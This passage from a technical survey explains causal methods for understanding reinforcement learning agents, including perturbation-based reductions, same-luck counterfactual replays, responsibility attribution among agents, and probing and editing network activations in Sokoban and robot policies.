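The baseline makes the decision at $s^*$ and every later one, so a large effect at $s^*$ does not mean that the decision at $s^*$ was important. If $s^*$ is the starting point, the effect is the whole difference in value between the two policies. Replacing only the action at $s^*$ and then returning to the original policy would isolate the effect of that decision.

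### A summary with one cause and one effect

Rankings show where decisions matter, but not what is good or bad about them. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, try to find out by adding small random shifts to the agent's actions. Their method is called nonlinear targeted causal reduction (nTCR). It treats an episode as a detailed causal model with a variable for every state, action and reward at every step, and learns a summary with only one cause, $Z$, and one effect, $Y$, which is the return. It works as follows:

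1. Draw a random shift for each action from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the policy and add each shift to the action it chooses. Repeat this for 100 episodes with the same shifts, so that the effects of chance average out.
3. Do the same for 100,000 different sequences of shifts.
4. Learn a function $\tau$ that turns an episode's states and actions into the number $Z$, a function $\omega$ that turns a sequence of shifts into a single shift of $Z$, and a straight line that predicts $Y$ from $Z$.

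The aim is interventional consistency, meaning that the summary responds to shifts in the same way as the full episode. There are two ways to get the result of a sequence of shifts $i$. One can run the agent with those shifts and compute $Z$ and $Y$ from the recording, or one can move $Z$ by $\omega(i)$ in the summary and let it predict $Y$. The consistency loss is the average difference between the two:

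$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\ \|\ P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat P^{(i)}$ is the distribution from the recordings, $P^{(\omega(i))}$ is the distribution from the summary, and $D$ measures how far apart they are, using their means, variances and correlation.

For example, suppose $\omega(i) = 2i_1 + 3i_2$ for a task with two actions. Shifting only the first action by 3 or only the second by 2 moves $Z$ by 6, so the summary predicts the same returns for both shifts. If the real returns differ, the loss goes up and training adjusts the functions. A smaller causal model is an exact causal abstraction of a larger one if it matches the larger model for every intervention. In practice, nTCR finds an approximate abstraction.

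Flexible functions can match means and variances but still give $Z$ a distribution with several peaks. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a second loss that pushes $Z$ towards a bell curve. In their tests, this helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the noise in the system.

### Is the summary unique?

If many different summaries fitted equally well, there would be little reason to believe any one of them. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$, under these conditions:

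- In the equation for each state and action, the noise and the shift are simply added to the rest.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and its distribution has a Fourier transform that is never zero, as is true of a bell curve.
- $Z$ has some effect on $Y$.
- The match is exact for every possible shift of every state and action.

The experiments with trained agents do not meet the last condition, because they shift only the actions and the match is approximate. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of the possible range, infinitely many summaries can bring the consistency loss to zero. The proof is therefore a reason to think the approach is sound, but it does not guarantee that a particular agent's explanation is the only one. Training the summary several times and comparing the results would be a useful check.

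The team also proved that exact summaries exist for a narrow family of models, in which the noise follows a bell curve and the target responds linearly to the noise and the shifts. They tested nTCR on ten random models from this family, each with nine causes and one target. The loss fell almost to zero, and $\tau$ and $\omega$ closely matched the known solutions. So the program can find the right summary when there is one, but we can't infer from this test whether a real control task has one.

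Those tests used large neural networks for $\tau$ and $\omega$, which nobody could read. For trained agents, Kekić and colleagues use a simpler form:

$$\tau(X) = \sum_{j,t,k} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X_t^j - \mu_{j,k})^2}{2 s_j^2}\right)$$

$X_t^j$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$. Each exponential is a smooth bump of width $s_j$ centred on the value $\mu_{j,k}$, and $w_{j,t,k}$ is its learned weight. Each variable has 128 bumps at each step. The result can be drawn as a heat map, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other, whose colours show which values at which times raise or lower $Z$. A similar map of $\omega$ shows which shifts would help.

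This form adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent combinations. The delivery robot's short route is worth taking only when the door is open and the battery is full, and adding a score for the door to a score for the battery can only approximate that.

### A biased pendulum and a robot that misses high balls

Kekić and colleagues first explained two policies for swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. The researchers shifted the motor's torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the total reward over the rest.

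For policy A, the heat maps linked high rewards to pendulums that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise, and low rewards to those that started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. This pattern was unexpected because the task is symmetrical. To confirm it, the team compared average rewards for the two starting areas and found a difference much larger than the statistical error. Because the starting positions were random, this is good evidence that the starting side affects the reward. However, each side went with one swing direction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the side from that of the direction.

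Policy B had a different fault. The map of $\omega$ indicated that more negative torque would improve the return, especially late in the episode. The pendulum's average position confirmed the problem, showing that the policy let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then pushed it through a full turn to get it back up. More negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping.

An earlier, linear version of the method also found the correction for policy B but missed policy A's bias. It gives each variable only one weight per step, so it can show that a larger angle is better or worse on average, but not that two separate ranges of angles lead to different results.

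The third agent was a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis with air-powered muscles. It received high rewards when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. It had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Of 400 missed balls that the team checked, more had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner. This agrees with the heat maps for two of the arm's joints, which link a high, extended racket to better results.

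The missed balls are good evidence that the racket was often too low and too close to the robot's base. They are weaker evidence about which balls are difficult, because judging difficulty requires comparing them with the balls the robot hit. They also do not test the finding about the timing of the swing, which one could test by delaying the swing by a few steps and measuring the reward.

These explanations take a lot of computation. Collecting the episodes took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for the table tennis robot, whose training had taken about ten hours on one multi-core processor. Adding a shift makes sense only for continuous actions such as torque. For choices such as "left" or "right", Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers from which the policy draws its choice, but they have not tested this.

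### How strong should the disturbance be?

The effect of a weak disturbance is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent's return has a standard deviation of 10 across episodes, and a shift raises the average by 0.5. The average of $n$ episodes has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 1,600 episodes to reduce the error to half the size of the effect. If a shift twice as large has twice the effect, 400 episodes are enough. Kekić and colleagues also found that the correct summary of their artificial models became harder to recover as the shifts became weaker relative to the noise.

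A strong disturbance takes the agent into states it would never normally reach. With 100 decisions in an episode and a mutation rate of 1%, about 37% of runs contain no replaced action. At 10%, almost every run contains several, so the program measures most decisions when the agent is already off course. Pouget and colleagues warn that too high a rate makes nearly every run fail, while too low a rate leaves many states untested. They set the rate by hand and adjust the return that counts as success to balance successes and failures.

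For nTCR, the team plotted the average return against the size of the shifts and chose the size at which the return began to fall clearly. This rule is sensible, but a good agent may correct for a shift and earn its usual return while passing through unusual states. Comparing the states visited with and without shifts would show this. Repeating the analysis with weaker and stronger shifts would test whether a finding depends on the size chosen.

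Pouget and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can rank decisions in states the agent rarely meets. Those rankings are useful for judging how the agent would cope when something goes wrong, but they should be kept separate from explanations of its ordinary success.

### Grouping situations that have the same causes

When the task's full MDP is available, a program can build a causal abstraction without disturbing an agent at all. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a property such as "the taxi's battery runs out" and compute the best achievable probability of avoiding or reaching it from every state. They collect states with similar probabilities into an effect set, and describe each state by simple statements such as "battery is at least 3". A cause is then a set of statements that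 meets two conditions:

- Every possible state that fits the statements is in the effect set, and at least one such state exists.
- Removing any of the statements makes this false.

If the effect in the delivery robot's task is that the short route yields more reward, the only cause is the pair "door open" and "battery full", because neither is sufficient alone. MeanRESP instead counts the door and the battery as two separate causes of the short route. If the effect is that the long route yields more reward, "door closed" and "battery low" are two separate causes.

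The program next merges states that satisfy the same causes. The robot has eight possible situations, counting the lamp. Grouping them by the two causes of the long route leaves four, because the lamp is not one of those causes. The reduction matters more in Schmidt and colleagues' taxi task, which has 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 by 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 by 100 grid.

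A merged state also needs transition probabilities, but the original states it combines may have different ones. The team compared averaging these probabilities, keeping a range of possible values, and treating the choice of original state as an opponent's move in a game. The game version performed best. On many standard test models, policies derived from the smaller model were nearly optimal for the original task, and causes found in a small version often carried over to larger ones.

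The program currently has to analyse the whole MDP before simplifying it, which limits how much the simplification saves. The causes also describe what the best policy could achieve from each state, rather than what a trained agent does. To explain a particular agent, one would first fix its policy and then compute the probabilities under that policy.

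## Replaying one episode to ask what would have happened otherwise

Disturbing an agent over thousands of episodes shows which decisions matter on average, but someone whose delivery robot stalled this morning wants to know whether that particular trip would have gone better by the other route.

Suppose the robot stalls on half of its trips by the short route and one in ten by the long route when its battery is low. This morning, a fault in its policy made it take the short route on a low battery, and it stalled.

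### Fresh luck and the same luck

One way to answer is to reset a simulator to the start of the trip, send the robot the long way and draw the random factors again. Over many such runs, the robot stalls 10% of the time. That rate is correct for low-battery trips in general, but it ignores what we can infer from the stall about this trip. Perhaps the battery was worn and the robot would have stalled on either route. The alternative is to keep that morning's random factors and change only the route. As with any counterfactual, this means inferring the likely values of those factors from the record, changing the action and recomputing the trip.

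Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove that replaying all recorded episodes under a new policy, each with its original luck, gives the same average return as running fresh simulations of that policy. Same-luck replay also estimates the new policy's return for each episode, so it can be used to find the episodes where the new policy would have mattered most.

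### What the data cannot settle

As with the hidden coin flips earlier, the answer depends on how the luck on one route relates to the luck on the other. Here are three possibilities for the robot, as shares of all low-battery trips:

| How the noises relate | Would stall on both routes | Only on the short | Only on the long | On neither | Chance of a stall on the long route, given one on the short |
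|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever stops it on the long route also stops it on the short | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Conditions that stop it on one route never stop it on the other | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

In all three rows, the robot stalls on 50% of trips by the short route and 10% by the long one. No number of logged trips can show which row is correct, and neither can an experiment that assigns routes at random, because the robot cannot take both routes on the same trip. The data show only that the answer lies between 0 and 0.2.

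A simulator gives a definite answer, but only because its programmer decided how random numbers determine whether a stall occurs. Two simulators with identical stall rates can give different answers for every replay. Restarting one simulator with the same random seed may not reproduce the same chance events either, because if the new action uses one more random number than the old one, every later event draws a different number.

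### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag choose one particular link between the noises. For each possible outcome $j$, their model draws a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The outcome is then

$$Y = \arg\max_j \big\{ \log P(Y = j \mid x) + g_j \big\}$$

where $x$ is the situation and action. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus its random number, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To infer the noise, a program can draw many sets of random numbers and keep those that reproduce the recorded outcome. It then reuses them with the new action's probabilities.

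This model is attractive because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Under this property, a different action can change the observed outcome to another only if it raises the other outcome's probability relative to that of the observed one. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second outcome occurred. One model without this property fits these probabilities but implies that the alternative would have led to the third outcome, even though the alternative makes the third less likely and the second no less likely. Stability rules out this change but allows a change to the fourth outcome, which the alternative makes more likely.

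For the robot, the Gumbel-max model gives 0.2, the top of the possible range, because any luck bad enough to cause a stall on the long route also causes one on the short route. This is plausible if the stalls come from a worn battery, but wrong if the two routes cause stalls for unrelated reasons.

Oberst and Sontag tried the model on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, removed glucose levels and diabetes status from the data, and trained a new policy on what remained. The new policy was worse than the old one, but two standard methods estimated that it was better. The same-luck replays overestimated it just as much on average, but they also showed which cases contributed to the error. In 10% of the recorded cases, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have survived under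 the new policy.

A doctor could check those cases against the full charts. In one, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended with the patient discharged from hospital. The replays were wrong about this patient, but they revealed a fault in the model. It had no glucose data and had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops.

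### The fewest changes that would have helped

An episode may contain twenty decisions, and a replay that changes all of them says little about which ones mattered. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model to find the best alternative with at most $k$ changed actions. Their program works backwards from the end of the episode. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest average reward available over the last $r$ steps from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left, let $a$ be the recorded action, and let $P_\tau$ be the same-luck transition probabilities at that step. Then

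$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big( R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c),\ \ \max_{a' \neq a}\Big[ R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a')\, h(s',r-1,c-1) \Big] \Big)$$

The first option keeps the recorded action, and the second uses one change to take the best alternative. The result is a rule instead of a fixed list of changes, because the record seldom determines the luck exactly and the new path could pass through different states. In artificial tasks, the number of different explanations for one episode grew quickly with $k$ when the environment was very random, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping $k$ low.

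Their therapy data covered 73 patients with 10 to 20 weekly sessions each. The state was one of five levels of depression, and the action was one of 11 discussion themes. With three changes, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, it improved by 9.5%. The program replaced some of that patient's sessions on cognitive restructuring (examining unhelpful thoughts) with behavioural activation (planning rewarding activities), mostly when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist from the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for people with severe symptoms.

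Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists chose nearly the best themes. This is a strong conclusion to draw from 73 patients and a five-level score that leaves out most of what a therapist knows. If therapists tended to choose behavioural activation for patients who were already recovering, it would look more effective in the records than it was.

### Changes that hold across many models

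A recommendation that depends on one guess about luck may fail under another. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, look for changes that would have worked under a whole family of models. They also allow for a second uncertainty, that the transition probabilities are themselves estimates from limited data. Their program works as follows:

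1. From recorded episodes, compute a range for each transition probability.
2. Convert these into ranges for the same-luck probabilities, using formulas that cover every allowed link between the noises.
3. Search for the fewest action changes that bring the expected return up to a target, assuming the least favourable probabilities in each range.

Without further assumptions, the ranges in step 2 are often as wide as 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore require stability and add a rule called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this rule, the observed outcome cannot become less likely in the replay, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. For the robot, the two rules narrow the range from 0–0.2 to 0.1–0.2. If the stall rate were known from the logs only to be between 0.4 and 0.6 on the short route and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the long one, the range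 would widen to 0.05–0.375.

Even the definition of stability affects the result. Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, while Oberst and Sontag apply it to every outcome that could have occurred. With only two outcomes and known stall rates, Oberst and Sontag's definition leaves a single answer, 0.2.

A test in a grid world separates the two uncertainties. The policy under study had a true average return of 333. With 10,000 recorded paths, the computed lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million paths, they narrowed to 241 and 389. With exact transition probabilities, they were still 249 and 387, a gap that more data cannot close.

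The team then compared the action changes that their method and a Gumbel-max version recommended. Both learned from 100,000 recorded paths. The table gives the average return over 100 episodes under the least favourable model, and the last column shows the return achievable with exact probabilities.

| Task | Gumbel-max | Lally and colleagues | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 227 | 283 | 283 |
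| Grid world, unreliable moves | −56.6 | −21.9 | −21.1 |
| Frozen Lake | −4.8 | 34.6 | 34.7 |
| Aircraft | −78.3 | −24.6 | −11.1 |

The method lost little by learning from data. Its lead over Gumbel-max is less surprising, because the test measures worst-case performance and only the robust method guards against unfavourable causal models. If the randomness had followed the Gumbel-max model, the ranking could have been different. The robust method had a clearer advantage in speed. On the aircraft task, its calculation took 10 seconds, compared with 293 for Gumbel-max.

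In one grid-world episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most paths, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have taken it to the goal on over 60% of paths. So the number of actions that count as mistakes depends on which alternative outcome the episode is compared with.

### Sampling other futures in traffic

Fresh luck avoids these assumptions, and for explaining an agent's choice it may be enough. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a program called CEMA that explains one agent's action among several agents. It needs only a model that can predict how the scene might continue:

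1. Roll the scene back to a moment before the action.
2. Sample possible futures (100 in their tests). The agent takes the action in some of them and not in others.
3. To find the agent's aims, compare the average rewards of the two groups, separately for travel time, collisions and so on.
4. To find causes in other agents' behaviour, fit a simple model (logistic regression) that predicts from that behaviour whether the agent takes the action, and rank the features by their weights.

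The ranking follows a psychological theory that people pick the causes that correlate most strongly with the outcome across imagined alternatives. In one scene, a car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA explains that changing lanes shortens the time to the goal and that the other car is slower and decelerating. The related system AXIS uses a language model to choose what to simulate.

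CEMA's causes matched explanations that the driving system's developers had written for four scenes, and still did when Gyevnar and colleagues put 20 vehicles in a scene, which gave 180 features. The ranking of causes also changed little with fewer samples or less accurate predictions of the other drivers. But four scenes are a small test, and stable correlations can still be misleading. Some features describe the period during and after the lane change. Once the self-driving car has moved into a free lane and sped up, the other car is "slower than us" partly because of the lane change. Setting the other car's speed in the simulator and counting lane changes would show whether that speed affects the decision to change lanes.

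Fifty-four people described the four scenes, and 200 others rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower, but the difference was not significant. Where CEMA's explanations were not in bold type, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. People who had just read explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars, but they had read both kinds, so the increase cannot be attributed to CEMA alone.

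### States that make failure more likely

The usual definition of an actual cause assumes that the noise is fixed. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses a version for systems with chance. Roughly, a state is a probabilistic actual cause of a failure if both can occur in the same run and failure by way of that state is more probable than failure without it when chosen background variables are the same in both cases.

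A small example is Mountain Car, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Noise sends the car to one of two states with equal probability. The probability that the car passes through the slower state and then fails is 0.345, compared with 0.15 for failing without passing through it, so the slower state is a cause of failure.

These figures mix how dangerous a state is with how often the car reaches it. Suppose 90% of runs pass through a state and 1% of those fail, while 5% of the other runs fail. The state would pass the test, with 0.009 against 0.005, even though runs that avoid it are five times as likely to fail. In the Mountain Car example, the failure rates after the two states are 0.69 and 0.30. Comparing these rates is fairer and supports the same conclusion. The paper's general formula makes the problem worse because it counts the whole probability of reaching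 the state, 0.5 in this example, as long as failure remains possible afterwards.

To find causes, the program turns the definition into logical constraints and passes them to a solver. This is slow on large models, so a second version merges similar states, looks for a cause that holds even in the least favourable case, and splits a merged state whenever it finds none. On an F-16 autopilot model with 13,842 states, this cut the time from 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes. On some small models, merging took more time than it saved.

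In another F-16 test, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The program identified a state after which failure was certain, defined by an altitude of 1,293 feet and specific values for speed, two angles and G-force. The researchers compared it with neighbouring states and concluded that the aircraft had climbed too fast, so a sharp correction broke the limit on negative G-force. The program itself output only the five values, without showing which of them mattered.

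The F-16 controller was conventional, while the controllers for Mountain Car and a lunar lander were trained with reinforcement learning. All three simulators were originally deterministic, and the researchers added noise with randomly generated probabilities. The tests therefore provide good evidence about the speed of the search but little about why these controllers fail in practice.

### Sharing responsibility among several agents

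When several agents act in turn, changing one action also changes what the others do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a bodyguard who can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. Suppose the bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine. A standard definition of actual cause lets us move the antidote to the wine while keeping the poison there. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

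Triantafyllou and colleagues add two requirements. First, the cause and any other changes needed to alter the outcome must together include nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's action therefore doesn't count as a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. Second, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when taking it.

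The second requirement matters for an assassin who poisons the water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the first attempt had not happened. Saving the victim takes two changes, but only the first concerns something the assassin did in the situation that actually arose. The other is a contingency, a further change needed for the test. An older formula gives an agent $m/k$ of the responsibility, where $m$ is the number of its actions in the cause and $k$ is the number of changes in total. The persistent assassin gets 1/2, while one who would have tried only once gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues use

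$$\frac{m}{|A| + |W| - w}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions in the cause, $|W|$ the number in the contingency, and $w$ the number of those in $W$ that belong to the agent itself. Both assassins now get 1, so an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by being ready to try again. The method also takes a weighted average over all the causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest score.

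In a card game with 12 actions, correcting the causes in this way changed the players' responsibilities by a total of up to 50–112%, depending on the scoring method. The choice of definition therefore matters, although the experiment does not show which one people would consider fair. Finding all the causes also takes a lot of computation, which *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces with a tree search.

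A related question is how a different action would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant whose sepsis treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

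To divide this effect, the program first keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have if the treatment had changed. The probability of success is then 0.374, which is 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 0.446 arises only when the patient's condition also responds to the new treatment. The program uses Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. It divides the second part among the patient's states, according to how much knowing the luck at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

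The calculation could equally well start with the patient's response, keeping all later decisions as they were, and attribute the rest of the effect to the decisions. The shares can then differ, because a better decision may help only a patient who has already improved. The 0.82 also depends on noise monotonicity, an untestable assumption about how the same chance factors would affect the patient under another treatment. A range would reflect this uncertainty better than a single number.

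## Intervening on the agent's internal activity and written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far changed the situation, the environment or the agent's actions, which are all outside the network. An analyst with access to the network can also change what happens between the situation and the action. When a network processes a situation, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations vary with the situation and may reveal what the agent has worked out. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst can change that too.

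### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a concept from the activations. A linear probe gives each class $k$ of the concept a score

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. It predicts the class with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. Suppose the delivery robot's network stores the state of the door and nothing about the lamp. A probe for the lamp would still be right on 95% of trips, because the lamp matches the door that often. A probe can also compute the concept from a copy of the input, so researchers compare it with a probe that is given only the input.

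To find out whether the network uses the concept, they change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the vector for class $k$ moves the activations towards those that the probe classifies as $k$. If the robot is about to take the short route, adding the vector for "door closed" should make it take the long one. Random vectors of the same size are the control, since any large disturbance might change the route.

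A successful edit does not prove that the analyst has named the concept correctly. If the network stores only the state of the door, the lamp probe has learned to detect that instead. Adding its vector for "lamp off" would then send the robot the long way, making the lamp look like a cause. The analyst can avoid this mistake by training the probe on trips where the lamp's state often does not match the door's, or by switching the real lamp.

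### Plans in a box-pushing game

In 2023, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made early edits of this kind to a maze-solving reinforcement learning agent. They found parts of its network that tracked the location of a goal, and could partly control where the agent went by changing those parts.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for whole plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game for simulating its moves. Its network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square.

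For each square, the team defined one concept as the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The correct class depends on the rest of the episode, so a probe that reads it from the activations is predicting what the agent will do.

The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at the matching position. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was still planning.

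To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited its internal activity by adding the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

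| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because once the agent abandons the short route, only the long one is left. Their success also varied widely between sets. The layer 3 results are still strong evidence that the agent follows the plans the probes decode, but the result for boxes in layer 1 is much weaker evidence.

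Bush and colleagues also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training. The agent solved more extra puzzles when given time to wait at the points where the probes could read its plans better. This agrees with their explanation, but both measures could have risen simply because the agent was improving.

### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The 32 numbers for each square form 32 grids per layer, called channels. They inspected all 96 channels in the network and labelled 59 of them path channels, most of which are active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. Another 16 represent things like the next move or the positions of targets, and the other 21 showed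 no clear pattern.

They tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing random sets of 37 path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

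The team then edited the agent's activations to try to make it take a different move that they had chosen, and compared their channels with probes.

| What they edited | Edits that produced the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Two groups of channels for the next move | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

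Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The figures for agent movement support this. The figures for box movement are weaker evidence, because the gap of 3.8 points is not much larger than the reported errors of 2.1 and 2.5 points. The agent-movement channels score low partly because the test included moves in which the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it is not.

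Because the team knew what the channels mean, they could also read the weights that connect them and describe how the network builds a plan. The network starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. Some weights then extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another path can replace it. If two paths for a box compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

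Two edits to the weights support this description. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, two equally good routes stayed active at once. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The same analysis shows that the agent prefers short routes without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent length at all. Paths grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and the agent takes it. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Training penalized the agent 0.1 points per step, which may explain why it developed the preference, but the network does not use that penalty when it chooses between paths.

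Their description is an approximate causal abstraction of the network. It leaves 21 channels unexplained, and erasing the non-path channels still did some harm.

### Automating the search for features

Inspecting every channel by eye is impractical in a large network. Taufeeque and colleagues automated the labelling for four more Sokoban networks by measuring how well each channel predicts movement, and the results agreed with their first analysis. Like a probe, this method shows that a channel predicts movement but not that the agent uses it, so an edit is still needed to confirm each label.

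In most networks, single channels are also harder to interpret. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It has more features than the layer has numbers, but only a few are active at a time. In the version used by *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), the features are

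$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The program keeps the 64 most active of 2,048 features and learns to rebuild $h$ from them. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance.

That study applies the method to a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train such policies on demonstrations rather than rewards, but the analysis works on any policy network. The study aimed to find out whether the activations carry information about success or failure. As with a probe, this information may not be a cause of failure.

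People still have to find out what the features mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of a game-playing agent with human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent selected. A feature is precise if the concept is usually present when the feature is active, so precision again measures how well the feature predicts the concept.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switches off one feature at a time while the robot policy is running. The researchers chose features in several ways, including by how closely their activity matched events in the task, and used randomly chosen features as a control. In OpenVLA, three of the event-related features accounted for nearly all of that group's effect on the success rate. In one part of another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, switching off any of the top three features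 badly damaged performance. The researchers think this happened because that part is sensitive to disturbance in general, not because the features have a special role in those events.

A feature's effect may also differ from what activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a program that investigates what activates a language model's features and how those features affect its output. Of the features it could interpret reliably, 70.7% had an effect on the output that differed in meaning from the input that activated them. If the same is true of robot policies, a feature that responds to an open door might do something other than make the robot go through it.

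Other programs look for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to produce a behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to explain a language model. It trains an agent to find circuits by removing connections from the model, and rewards it for circuits that stay faithful to the model under intervention. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find circuits for new ones without a fresh search.

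### Changing what a model writes

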